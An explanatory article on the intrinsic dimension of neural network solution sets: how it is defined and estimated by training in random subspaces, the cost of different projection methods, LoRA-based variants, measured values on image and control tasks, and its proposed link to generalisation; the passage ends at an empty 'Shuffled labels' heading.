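# The intrinsic dimension of neural network solution sets as a measure of complexity for generalisation

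## What is the intrinsic dimension of a network's solution set?

The intrinsic dimension of a neural network's solution set is the number of independent constraints that the network's parameters must satisfy for the network to perform its task. It is often far smaller than the number of parameters. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduced the quantity and a way to estimate it. In one case, a network with 199,210 parameters for recognising handwritten digits needed only about 750 freely adjustable numbers to reach 90% of the accuracy of ordinary training. Researchers use the quantity to compare how hard different tasks are, and have proposed it as a measure of model complexity that might help explain why very large networks predict well on data outside their training set.

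### Parameters, loss and error

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In image classification, the network takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs a label such as "cat" or "ship", and the parameters determine which pictures get which label. A full list of $D$ parameter values is a point in $D$-dimensional space, much as a pair of coordinates is a point on a map. $D$ is called the network's ambient dimension and ranges from a few hundred in toy networks to many billions in large ones.

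Training usually starts from a random point in this space and moves it in small steps. The loss steers the movement: it is a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the correct labels on a set of training examples. For $n$ examples with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$,

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $f_w$ is the network with parameters $w$ and $\ell$ is the penalty for one example. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, repeatedly works out in which direction the loss falls fastest and takes a short step that way. It helps to picture the loss as a landscape of hills and valleys over the parameter space. Once someone has chosen the data and the architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections), the whole landscape is settled. The starting point and the algorithm only decide which part of it a training run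 visits.

The purpose of training a network to low loss on the training examples is to have it label new examples correctly. Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong, and test error is the same share on examples that the experimenters held back. The generalisation gap is the difference between the error on new data and the error on the training data. A good network needs both low training error and a small gap. For example, a network that guesses at random among ten labels has a gap near zero, but it is wrong about 90% of the time on both the training and the held-back examples.

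Many different parameter settings can do the same job, and together they form a region of the $D$-dimensional space. Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, write the region as a loss sublevel set,

$$S(\epsilon) = \{\, w \in \mathbb{R}^D : L(w) \le \epsilon \,\},$$

that is, all settings whose loss is at or below a chosen value $\epsilon$. The solution set is such a region, or the analogous one in which accuracy exceeds a threshold. Somebody has to pick the threshold, and a stricter choice gives a smaller set.

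### Why the parameter count is a poor measure of complexity

Statisticians have long worried that a very flexible model will overfit, matching the accidents of its training data and doing badly on other data. Statistical learning theory formalises this worry using the capacity of a class of functions, which is roughly its ability to fit arbitrary labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) set out the central result in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. If the capacity is finite and there are enough examples, training error is probably close to true error for every function in the class at once, including the one that training selects. The guarantee is stronger when the capacity is smaller. A neural network's capacity grows with its number of weights, which suggests that a network with more weights than training examples should overfit badly.

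*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed how little this reasoning explains about networks in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The network had 1,649,402 parameters, about 33 for every training image. They used no explicit measures against overfitting, yet the network labelled every training image and 85.75% of the test images correctly. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same network with the same algorithm and settings. It again fitted all 50,000 training labels, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about chance. Networks in the same series of experiments also fitted images of pure noise.

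The generalisation gap thus rose from about 14 percentage points to about 90, while the architecture, parameter count and algorithm stayed the same. No measure that depends on those alone can explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the field had yet to find a "precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple".

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) disputes that this was a mystery. It argues that the result is a problem only for theories that penalise the size of the whole class of functions, and that older theories, based on how compactly the trained function can be described, explain it well. Wilson gives the example of a 150th-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. It fits simple data with a simple curve, but can also fit pure noise exactly. Wilson adds that many large language models are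 not overparametrised, so the original puzzle, which concerns models with more parameters than examples, does not apply to them.

There is little dispute that the parameter count is a poor proxy for complexity. Wilson makes this point, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) raises the same doubt about "double descent", a curve in which test error falls, rises and falls again as the parameter count grows. The count can also understate complexity. The family of curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ has a single parameter, $\alpha$, but infinite capacity. For any number $k$, there are $k$ points on the line such that, however they are labelled positive or negative, the sign of some curve in the family matches every label.

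### Counting constraints

Li and colleagues proposed counting the conditions a solution has to meet, and they illustrated the idea with a toy problem simple enough to solve by hand. The problem has 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100, with no network or data. The loss is the squared error in ten conditions: the first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to the tenth.

If we start from a solution, raise one number in the first group by 0.3 and lower another in that group by 0.3, the sum stays at 1 and the loss stays at zero, so we reach another solution. Within each group, we can choose 99 of the numbers freely, and the required sum then determines the last one. Each group therefore gives 99 independent directions in which we can move while keeping the loss at zero, and the ten groups together give 990. The solution set is a flat, 990-dimensional surface inside the 1,000-dimensional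 space, and only ten independent directions lead off it.

With $s$ for the dimension of the solution set, the definition is

$$D = d_{\text{int}} + s,$$

and in the toy problem $1000 = 10 + 990$. The intrinsic dimension $d_{\text{int}}$ is what geometers call the codimension of the solution set, the ambient dimension minus the set's own. In ordinary three-dimensional space one equation picks out a plane, with dimension 2 and codimension 1, and two equations usually pick out a line, with dimension 1 and codimension 2. For a real network nobody can do this algebra, so Li and colleagues estimate $d_{\text{int}}$ by letting training move only along a few randomly chosen directions and looking for the smallest number of directions at which it succeeds. In the toy problem success first came at ten.

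In this literature, the intrinsic dimension $d_{\text{int}}$ is $D - s$, the number of parameters minus the dimension of the solution set, so a *small* intrinsic dimension means a *large* solution set. Elsewhere in mathematics, the intrinsic dimension of a set is the dimension of the set itself, which here would be 990. If the toy problem is enlarged to 2,000 parameters in ten groups of 200, $d_{\text{int}}$ stays at 10 while $s$ rises to 1,990, so the new parameters add only redundancy. "Large" refers only to dimension. Li and colleagues warn that one cannot compare volumes across spaces of different dimension, and that the safe statement is about the ratio $s/D$, which rises from 0.99 to 0.995 in this example.

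The term "intrinsic dimension" has other uses in machine learning. For a dataset, it is roughly the number of variables needed to describe the points. Researchers compute similar figures for a network's internal activations and for the path its parameters follow during training. These quantities differ from the codimension of the solution set, and a low value of one does not imply a low value of another.

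When the equation is applied to networks, the solution set has to allow some tolerance, because their loss almost never reaches exactly zero. Any point whose loss is strictly below $\epsilon$ is surrounded by a small ball of points that also qualify, so the set technically has the full dimension $D$ and codimension zero. It can still be thin in some directions, as the toy problem shows. If the ten squared errors may add up to $\epsilon$, the solutions are all the points within a distance of $\sqrt{\epsilon}/10$ of the 990-dimensional surface. For $\epsilon = 0.01$ they form a slab reaching 0.01 to either side, extremely thin in ten directions and endless in the other 990. Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, call the number of thin directions in a low-loss region its "effective codimension", which better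 describes what experiments on networks estimate. This number depends on how low a loss one demands. The number of random directions that training needs also depends on the starting point, which is why Larsen and colleagues prefer the name "threshold training dimension".

Curvature makes the estimate looser still. A random subspace of dimension $D - s$ or more almost surely meets a flat solution set, but it is not guaranteed to meet a set of arbitrary shape, and the solution sets of networks need not be flat.

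*Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) describes a network of 775 parameters trained to solve a differential equation. Training along 50 random directions brought it to about the same final loss as training all 775 parameters, which suggests 50 effective constraints or fewer. Each random direction mixes all the weights, so every weight still changes during training, but not independently of the rest. *Measuring trainable degrees of freedom in materials graph neural networks* (2026) states that its own method neither finds a sparse subset of important parameters nor makes the finished network smaller.

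### Why few free numbers might mean good generalisation

The loss depends on the labels, so the same network can have one intrinsic dimension on real labels and another on random ones. This makes intrinsic dimension more informative than the parameter count, which is the same for both. The expectation that a low intrinsic dimension goes with a small generalisation gap rests on an argument about chance.

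On a task with yes-or-no labels and 20 training examples, a function that answers at random has about one chance in a million of getting all 20 right. If someone names a single function in advance and it gets all 20 right, luck is a poor explanation, and we should expect the function to do well on new examples. If someone instead tries a thousand random functions and reports the best, the chance of a perfect score by luck is about one in a thousand. With a million random functions, a perfect score is more likely than not, so it is no evidence that the function will do well on new examples. The strength of the evidence from a perfect score depends on how many functions the search could have picked from, relative to how many examples the chosen function had to fit.

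Ordinary training selects from all the networks that $D$ parameters can express. Training along $d$ random directions, which the experimenter fixes without looking at the labels, selects from a much smaller set. Li and colleagues note that the trained digit-recognising network can be stored as 750 numbers plus two random seeds, which regenerate the starting point and the directions. This takes 3.2 kilobytes instead of 793, so the search cannot return more networks than there are 3.2-kilobyte files. That number is huge, but it is far smaller than the number of ways to label 50,000 digits, so a good fit is very unlikely to be an accident.

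The sine curves show that having few free numbers limits the choice only if each number has limited precision. A single number with unlimited decimal places can encode the labels of any number of examples. Li and colleagues assume 32 bits per number. Strictly speaking, the limit comes from the total number of bits, and the intrinsic dimension matters because it keeps that total down.

The argument does not require these networks to be simple, so it does not matter that each of their weights is a mixture of random directions. As Sterkenburg and colleagues stress about the classical theory, the guarantee comes from the small size of the collection, not the simplicity of its members, and it holds equally for a small collection of very complicated functions. A more serious difficulty is that the argument covers the network that training finds inside the random subspace. The networks people use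 come from training all $D$ parameters at once, and the existence of a solution with 750 free numbers does not by itself show that ordinary training finds a solution that can be described with similarly few.

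## How is intrinsic dimension measured?

Li and colleagues estimate the intrinsic dimension by training in random subspaces of increasing dimension $d$. In every run the network's parameters follow the formula

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P w.$$

Here $\theta$ is the full list of $D$ parameters, and $w$ now stands for the $d$ numbers that training adjusts. The starting point $\theta_0$ and the $D \times d$ matrix $P$ are chosen at random and stay fixed during training.

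### The procedure

1. Draw $\theta_0$ at random, in the same way as for ordinary training.
2. Fill $P$ with random numbers and scale each column to length one. Each column is a direction in the $D$-dimensional parameter space.
3. Set $w$ to zero, so that the network starts exactly at $\theta_0$.
4. Train only $w$. The computer works out the gradient for all $D$ parameters as usual and multiplies it by the transpose of $P$, which gives the slope of the loss along each of the $d$ directions.
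5. Record the accuracy on held-out (validation) examples, and repeat with a larger $d$.
6. Report the smallest $d$ at which the accuracy reaches 90% of a reference network's, usually the best one from ordinary training. This number is called $d_{90}$.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) illustrate the last step in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. If ordinary training reaches 85% accuracy, $d_{90}$ is the smallest dimension at which subspace training reaches $0.9 \times 85\% = 76.5\%$.

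Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to each other. Because the columns also have unit length, a step in $w$ moves the network about the same distance in the full parameter space.

Subspace training starts from $\theta_0$ rather than the origin because a network with several layers cannot begin to learn if all its weights are zero. Each layer then passes only zeros to the next, and the gradient of every weight is zero. For a network trained from scratch, $\theta_0$ can be a random initialisation of a kind known to work well in practice. For a pretrained model, $\theta_0$ is the pretrained weights, so setting $w = 0$ recovers that model.

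Li and colleagues give another reason for a random start, which is that it avoids structure that solution sets can have around the origin. This structure arises, for example, in a network with no constant offsets, built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the network's weights by the same positive number leaves every predicted label unchanged, so the settings that classify correctly form rays from the origin. A subspace through the origin either contains a whole ray or misses it, which could make success unusually likely or unlikely.

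### Choosing the threshold

Li and colleagues also tried a 100% threshold, at which subspace training has to be statistically indistinguishable from the reference, but the measured dimension varied widely. Matching a very well-tuned reference could take nearly all $D$ dimensions. In other cases, restricting training to a subspace slightly reduced overfitting, and the tiny gain in accuracy meant that a much smaller subspace met the threshold. The accuracy curve is almost flat near the top, so small changes in accuracy can change the measured dimension a lot. For example, if accuracy rises by only 0.1 percentage points between $d = 5{,}000$ and $d = 10{,}000$, noise of that size can double the measured dimension. After looking at a number of these curves, Li and colleagues chose 90% as a compromise between good solutions and stable measurements.

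The threshold is relative, so a better reference network raises it. On CIFAR-10, LeNet, an older and weaker design, needed 2,900 dimensions to reach the accuracy that Li and colleagues required of it. A 20-layer residual network needed 1,000 to 2,000 to reach the same accuracy, but 20,000 to 50,000 to reach 90% of its own accuracy, which was much higher than LeNet's. The residual network therefore counts as simpler than LeNet if both have to meet the same threshold, but more complex if each has to meet its own.

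The measure of success can also change with the task. When labels are random, accuracy on new examples stays at chance, so Li and colleagues use training accuracy instead.

The "90" in $d_{90}$ is a percentage of performance, whereas Larsen and colleagues use 90% as a percentage of runs. They repeat training with fresh random draws, up to ten times for each $d$, and report the smallest $d$ at which at least 90% of runs reach a given loss. Cheng and colleagues report the dimension at which half the runs do. Repetition may matter less than one would expect. In three runs per dimension on handwritten digits, Li and colleagues found that results varied little between random subspaces, and they relied on single runs in some other experiments.

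### Why the result is only an estimate

When training succeeds at some $d$, that subspace contains a solution, but when it fails, the optimiser may have missed one. Larsen and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as approximate lower bounds on the probability that a random subspace contains a solution.

A curved solution set causes a different problem, which even a perfect optimiser would face. Suppose a network has two parameters and its solutions form a circle of radius 1. The circle is one-dimensional, so its codimension is 1, and if it were a straight line, almost every random line would cross it. But a random line through a starting point 2 units from the centre hits the circle only one time in three, and from 10 units away only about one time in sixteen. A researcher who requires reliable success would therefore measure an intrinsic dimension of 2 rather than 1.

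The circle also shows why the starting point matters. Larsen and colleagues tested this on image networks by running a few steps of ordinary training before they drew the random subspace. For high target accuracies, 8 such steps lowered the threshold training dimension more than 4 did, and 16 lowered it further.

Failed optimisation and curvature both push the measured value above the codimension, and Aghajanyan and colleagues describe their values as upper bounds. The tolerance in the definition of a solution lowers the measured value, because a solution can miss the exact minimum by a small amount. Cheng and colleagues built an artificial loss over 4,096 parameters, with 128 steep directions and the rest flat, and calculated the lowest loss in each random subspace exactly. Because of the tolerance, half the subspaces contained a solution at about 115 dimensions rather than 128.

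### Making the projection affordable

The main practical obstacle is the matrix $P$, because a dense $P$ has $dD$ random entries and every training step has to multiply by it. RoBERTa-Large, a pretrained language model, has about 355 million parameters, and Aghajanyan and colleagues calculate that a dense $P$ with $d = 1{,}000$ would take up 1.42 terabytes. Li and colleagues could not go beyond 1,000 dimensions with a dense $P$, even for a network of only 62,006 parameters.

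They therefore used two constructions that take less computation. The sparse projection sets all but about one in $\sqrt{D}$ entries to zero, and the rest are plus or minus the same value. For the network with 62,006 parameters, about one entry in 249 is nonzero. The columns are still nearly perpendicular.

The Fastfood transform never writes the matrix out. It replaces it with a chain of simple matrices,

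$$M = H G \Pi H B,$$

which act on $w$ from right to left. $B$ flips the signs of randomly chosen entries, $H$ mixes all the entries together, $\Pi$ shuffles them, $G$ multiplies each by a random number from a normal distribution, and $H$ mixes them again. $H$ is a Hadamard matrix, a square table of $+1$s and $-1$s with perpendicular rows, and a fast algorithm can multiply by it using only additions and subtractions. One chain returns as many numbers as it receives, so the method stacks about $D/d$ independent chains to produce all $D$ parameters. With 60 million parameters and $d$ at 1% of $D$, Li and colleagues measured 0.8 seconds for one pass forward and back through the projection. They estimated that a dense matrix would take 73 minutes.

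Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, build the large matrix from two small ones. They use the Kronecker product $A \otimes B$, which replaces each entry $a$ of $A$ with the block $aB$. Their two projectors are

$$P_\oplus = \frac{\mathbf{1} \otimes R_1 + R_2 \otimes \mathbf{1}}{\sqrt{2D}}, \qquad P_\otimes = \frac{Q_1 \otimes Q_2}{\sqrt{D}},$$

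where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $\sqrt{D}$ ones, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are random $\sqrt{D} \times d$ matrices, and $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are random $\sqrt{D} \times \sqrt{d}$ matrices. If we lay the $D$ parameters out in a square grid, the sum projector $P_\oplus$ changes each parameter by a number for its row plus a number for its column. Lotfi and colleagues give the costs as $O(d\sqrt{D})$ for the sum and $O(\sqrt{dD})$ for the product. These are also the numbers of random entries to store; writing out the resulting parameters takes at least another $D$ operations.

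Cheng and colleagues save memory by storing only a random seed and regenerating the entries of a dense matrix whenever they need them. The amount of arithmetic stays the same.

| Projection | Cost | Memory for RoBERTa-Large at $d = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | $O(dD)$ | 1.42 TB |
| Dense, regenerated from a seed | $O(dD)$ time | a few bytes |
| Sparse | $O(d\sqrt{D})$ | about 0.45 GB |
| Fastfood | $O(D \log d)$ time, $O(D)$ memory | a few GB |
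| Kronecker sum | $O(d\sqrt{D})$ | about 0.15 GB |
| Kronecker product | $O(\sqrt{dD})$ | about 5 MB |

The memory figures below the first row are calculated from the formulas, assuming 4 bytes per number, except for the sparse matrix, where Li and colleagues' software uses 24. The constructions that use less memory need not be less accurate. When Lotfi and colleagues adapted a pretrained image network to CIFAR-10, the dense, sparse and Kronecker product projections performed almost identically at each $d$.

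### Letting layers move by different amounts

These projections ignore the division of a network into layers. Aghajanyan and colleagues reasoned that the layers of a language model specialise, so a new task may need large changes in some and small changes in others. Their variant, structure-aware intrinsic dimension (SAID), gives each layer its own trainable scale. For a network with $m$ layers, the parameters of layer $i$ are

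$$\theta_i = \theta_{0,i} + \lambda_i\,(P w')_i,$$

where $w'$ has $d - m$ entries and the $m$ scales $\lambda_i$ make up the rest of the $d$ trainable numbers. On a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same, SAID lowered the measured $d_{90}$ of RoBERTa-Large from 322 to 207. On a larger task with pairs of questions, both methods gave 774.

The scales multiply the other trainable numbers, so the parameter settings that SAID can reach form a curved set rather than a flat subspace. SAID still counts trainable numbers, but the geometric argument about a random flat subspace meeting the solution set no longer applies directly.

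### Redrawing the subspace during training

Gressmann, Eaton-Rosen and Luschi (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Training in Low Dimensional Random Bases*, changed the method more fundamentally. At every training step, they draw $d$ new random directions, move the full parameter vector along them, and then discard them. With 250 directions, a convolutional network with 122,570 parameters reached 54.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 37.2% for a fixed subspace and 81.4% for ordinary training. Redrawing the directions also outperformed a fixed subspace on every other network and dataset they tried.

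This is a better way to train, but it no longer measures how many dimensions a solution needs. With a fixed subspace, 250 numbers and the random seeds are enough to store the final network. When the directions are redrawn at each step, 491 steps are enough to span all 122,570 dimensions, so the final network can lie anywhere in the parameter space. Storing it in the same way would take 250 numbers per step. Gressmann and colleagues reached 48.2% accuracy with only two directions per step over 2.5 million steps, but this does not mean that the task has an intrinsic dimension of about two.

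They did find that using more directions per step led to a higher final accuracy, which they considered consistent with Li and colleagues' results. But in another experiment, they trained a network in the ordinary way until it was more accurate than the redrawing method ever gets, then switched to redrawn directions. Its accuracy fell back to that method's usual level. The network had already reached a better solution, so the poor quality of the steps, rather than a lack of solutions within reach, probably limits the method's accuracy.

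### A measured value belongs to a whole set-up

Even with a fixed subspace, the measured intrinsic dimension depends on much more than the task. Architecture has a large effect. For the same handwritten digits, Li and colleagues measured about 750 for a fully connected network and 290 for a convolutional one. Researchers often want to learn about the effect of architecture, but other influences on the measurement are less welcome.

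The optimiser affects both the subspace runs and the reference network. Li and colleagues found that Adam, which adapts the step size for each coordinate, generally gave higher intrinsic dimensions than plain gradient descent, because it made the reference network more accurate. When Cheng and colleagues kept the target loss fixed, gradient descent with momentum instead needed 1.6 to 2 times as many dimensions as a version of Adam on a small convolutional network. They found no difference on a tiny digit classifier.

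The choice of projection can also affect the measured dimension, although Lotfi and colleagues found close agreement between projections. When Cheng and colleagues replaced random Gaussian directions with a Hadamard-based construction, the dimension at which half the runs succeeded fell from 6,144 to 3,072 for the convolutional network, but rose from 939 to 1,195 for the digit classifier. Relaxing the permitted excess loss from 0.01 to 0.20 lowered the measured dimension by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.6.

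How well the experimenter trains the reference network can matter even more. Cheng and colleagues first found that about 6,000 dimensions were enough for a residual network with 11 million parameters on CIFAR-10. They then retrained the full network with settings closer to those of the subspace runs. Its loss fell substantially, and none of the dimensions they had tried reached the new target. Training time and learning rate also matter for the subspace runs, because a run that stops too early or uses a poor learning rate counts as a failure. Aghajanyan and colleagues therefore tried four learning rates at each dimension.

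How a network's weights are scaled also affects the result. An example is the two-weight network $f(x) = b \max(0, a x)$, trained only to output 1 for the input 1. The solutions are the points with $ab = 1$ and $a > 0$, a curve with codimension 1. We start at $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and train along a random line through that point. On such a line $a = 1 - kb$, where $k$ depends on the direction. If $k$ is zero or negative, $ab$ eventually reaches 1 as $b$ grows. If $k$ is positive, $ab$ rises to a maximum of $1/(4k)$ and then falls, so the line contains a solution only if $k \le 1/4$. Overall, 58% of lines contain a solution.

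If we multiply the first weight by 10, the starting point becomes $a = 10$, $b = 0$. The network still outputs 0 for every input, and the solution set is the same. But the maximum of $ab$ is now $25/k$, so every line with $k \le 25$ contains a solution, and 99% of all lines do. If we require success in 90% of runs, the threshold training dimension is 2 from the first starting point and 1 from the second, although the network computes the same function at both.

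Large ReLU networks have the same freedom. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing another layer's by the same number leaves the function unchanged but changes all the common measures of the loss's curvature. According to *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020), the same holds for the weights into and out of a single neuron. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) used this kind of argument against explaining generalisation by the flatness of the loss around a solution, because a change of parameters can make a flat minimum sharp without affecting any prediction.

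The objection also applies to random subspaces. A random direction changes all weights by similar amounts, so the relative change is larger in layers with smaller weights. Rescaling can therefore change the dimension at which training in a random subspace succeeds, even though it does not change the codimension of an exact, smooth solution set. Li and colleagues recognised a related problem, that subspace training might neglect some parameters when their scales differ greatly, and suggested rescaling the parameters to compensate.

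### Sweeping over LoRA sizes instead

Several recent studies of language models replace random projection with LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a pretrained $m \times n$ weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds a product of two thin trainable matrices,

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n$. The rank $r$ sets the size of the update. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, train with 20 or 30 LoRA configurations that differ in rank and in which matrices they change. They define the intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of trainable parameters that reaches a set training accuracy. They chose LoRA because random projections of all the parameters are hard to optimise in large models. Their threshold is the same for every training set they compare, since 90% of each set's own best accuracy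 would mean a different standard for each.

LoRA gives a different quantity from the one Li and colleagues measure. It trains both $A$ and $B$, so the directions of movement adapt to the task, whereas a random projection fixes them in advance. The set of possible updates is also curved. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) gives its dimension as $r(m + n - r)$ for each matrix. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix at rank 8, the dimension is 32,704, slightly less than the 32,768 numbers LoRA trains, because different pairs of $A$ and $B$ can have the same product. The total across the 64 matrices of the model in that study is about 2.1 million, far above the $d_{90}$ of 1,600 or less that it cites from Aghajanyan and colleagues.

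The measured value also cannot be lower than the number of trainable parameters in the smallest LoRA configuration tested. Prasad and colleagues start their sweep at rank 1 in two types of matrix per layer, so they could not have found that a few hundred parameters are enough. They acknowledge that methods of this kind give only an upper bound, which may be loose. Studies also measure intrinsic dimension in different units. *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning* (2026) defines it as the smallest *rank* that comes close enough to a target loss, so a value of 8 there can mean millions of trainable parameters.

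More trainable parameters do not always make success more likely. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) describes a LoRA sweep on a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1, with 2.7 million trainable parameters, and 4.7% at rank 128, with 348 million. The sweep used a single random seed. Good solutions still existed at rank 128, because every rank-1 update is also available there, but the optimiser failed to find or keep one. A search that tests only a few sizes and assumes that larger ones are always easier could therefore miss the smallest size that works.

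## What values have been found for networks trained from scratch?

Li and colleagues measured $d_{90}$ for image classifiers and for networks that control simulated machines or play a video game. In all but one of these tasks, training needed less than 5% of the available dimensions.

| Task | Network | $D$ | $d_{90}$ | $d_{90}/D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 | 0.4% |
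| MNIST | LeNet (convolutional) | 44,426 | 290 | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 62,006 | 2,900 | 4.7% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | SqueezeNet (convolutional) | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 | over 40% |
| Inverted pendulum | Fully connected | 562 | 4 | 0.7% |
| Humanoid | Fully connected | 166,673 | 700 | 0.4% |
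| Pong | Convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 | 0.6% |

The rows use different accuracy thresholds. The threshold is roughly 90% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it is 50% for the fully connected network and about 52% for LeNet, which is 90% of LeNet's baseline accuracy of 58%. The required dimension rises steeply around this level. In a separate experiment with a threshold of 45%, LeNet needed 1,000 dimensions instead of 2,900.

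SqueezeNet reached 34.34% accuracy on ImageNet when trained in 500,000 dimensions, compared with 55.5% under ordinary training. It needed about 50% to count as a solution. Each run took six to seven days on four graphics processors, and Li and colleagues could only conclude that the intrinsic dimension is above 500,000.

The last three rows are control tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart, making a simulated human walk, and playing the video game Pong from the screen image. Performance is measured by total reward. The training method, evolution strategies, tries random changes to the parameters and moves towards those that score better. Four dimensions were enough to balance the pole perfectly. Walking needed about as many dimensions as classifying digits, although walking seems harder. Li and colleagues measured an intrinsic dimension of 25 instead of 4 when they used a different learning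 algorithm on a simpler simulation of the balancing problem.

In *From Parameters to Behaviors*, Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025) compressed the parameters of control networks by up to five orders of magnitude while keeping most of the networks' range of behaviour. They learned the low-dimensional space instead of drawing it at random, so their results are not values of $d_{90}$. They conjecture that the dimension depends on the complexity of the environment rather than the size of the network.

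### Larger networks for the same task

Li and colleagues tested the effect of network size on MNIST with 20 fully connected networks, which had one to five hidden layers of 50 to 400 units each. Their parameter counts ranged from 39,760 to 959,610, a factor of 24.1. The dimension needed for 90% accuracy varied by a factor of only 1.33, and much of that variation may be noise. When the threshold was instead set at 90% of each network's own accuracy, the factor was 1.42.

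Across this range, almost every added parameter added a dimension to the solution set rather than a constraint. Li and colleagues suggest that this redundancy may be why large networks are easier to train. But they measured dimension, not volume, so their results don't show whether solutions fill a larger fraction of parameter space in larger networks.

*Kilobyte Models* (Dhayalkar, 2026) found a similar pattern with convolutional networks. Its method generates all the weights from $d$ trainable numbers using a fixed random matrix and a function that limits the range of the results, so the reachable settings form a slightly curved surface. With 1,024 trainable numbers, a network of 105,866 parameters reached 96.7% accuracy on MNIST, and one of 538,081 parameters reached 96.0%. On FashionMNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format, they reached 85.9% and 85.6%. All four results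 are above 90% of the accuracy that ordinary training achieved, so the equivalent of $d_{90}$ is at most 1,024 in each case. It could be lower, because no smaller $d$ was tested.

Matching ordinary training more closely took more numbers. With 4,096, the larger network reached 98.5% accuracy on MNIST and 88.7% on FashionMNIST, compared with 99.2% and 92.5% for ordinary training. After further training with rounding, the network still reached 98.45% on MNIST with only four bits for each of the 4,096 numbers.

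The intrinsic dimension varies more with network size when the accuracy target is higher for larger networks. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues varied the size of fully connected networks by a factor of 12.16. The dimension needed for 50% accuracy varied by a factor of 1.52, but the dimension needed for 90% of each network's own accuracy varied by a factor of 5.0.

*Measuring trainable degrees of freedom in materials graph neural networks* found no such stability for ALIGNN, which predicts properties of materials from the arrangement of their atoms. When its parameter count rose from about 86,000 to 1.06 million, the required dimension also rose about twelvefold. This result covers three network sizes and one property, bulk modulus (a material's stiffness under compression). Each size had its own reference, so differences in accuracy may explain some of the growth.

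The two studies also differ in how close a match they require. The materials study allows an error at most 10% above the reference network's, while the other study requires only 90% of the reference network's accuracy. If the reference network reaches 99% accuracy on MNIST, a network with about 89% accuracy passes, even though its error rate is about eleven times as high. The number of dimensions needed for a rough solution may therefore stay almost constant while the number needed for a close match grows with the network.

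### Small networks as an alternative

Because 90% accuracy on MNIST is easy to reach, Li and colleagues checked whether small networks trained in the ordinary way could reach it with as few parameters as subspace training. They trained 1,000 fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers of 2 to 25 units. For most accuracy levels, the smallest network that reached the level had more parameters than subspace training needed.

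Part of this gap arises because each unit in the first hidden layer has a separate weight for each of the 784 pixels, so even the smallest network in the comparison has 1,600 parameters. A convolutional network avoids this by applying one small set of weights across the whole image. Some small convolutional networks came close to the results of subspace training, while others needed far more parameters.

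Larsen and colleagues compared random subspaces with "lottery tickets". To make a ticket, they trained a network for two passes through the data, deleted its smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their starting values and trained those again. Choosing the weights this way uses information from the data, unlike choosing a random subspace, but for the same number of trainable values, lottery tickets did no better than random subspaces, except for one small network on CIFAR-10. The comparison stops at 4,096 dimensions because larger projections required too many computing resources.

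### Shuffled pixels

Li and colleagues also measured how the dimension changes when the data lose their structure. They applied one random rearrangement of the pixel positions to every training and test image in MNIST. The rearranged images look like noise to a person, but they contain the same information as the originals, because reversing the rearrangement restores every image.

The architecture of a fully connected network does not depend on which pixels are neighbours. If its first-layer weights are rearranged in the same way as the pixels, it computes exactly what it did before. As expected, its intrinsic dimension stayed at 750 when the pixels were shuffled. LeNet detects small local patterns, which shuffling destroys, and its dimension rose from 290 to 1,400, almost twice that of the fully connected network. However, a summary table in the paper's appendix gives 650 instead of 1,400.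 Both values are well above 290, but only 1,400 would make LeNet worse than the fully connected network on these images.

LeNet's design assumes that useful patterns in images are local and that the same pattern can appear anywhere. To separate the effects of these two assumptions, Li and colleagues built versions of the network without one or both.

| Version of LeNet | $d$ for 90% on MNIST | $d$ for 45% on CIFAR-10 |
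|---|---|---|
| Local patterns, same weights everywhere | 290 | 1,000 |
| Local patterns, separate weights at each position | 600 | 2,750 |
| Patterns across the whole image, same weights everywhere | 425 | 2,500 |
| Neither assumption | 2,000 | 35,000 |

Both assumptions lower the dimension, and removing both raises it 35-fold on CIFAR-10. The measured value thus reflects how well an architecture suits the data. The last version is fully connected but needs 2,000 dimensions on MNIST, so the figure of about 750 does not hold for all fully connected networks, and Li and colleagues warn against assuming that it does.

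### Shuffled labels

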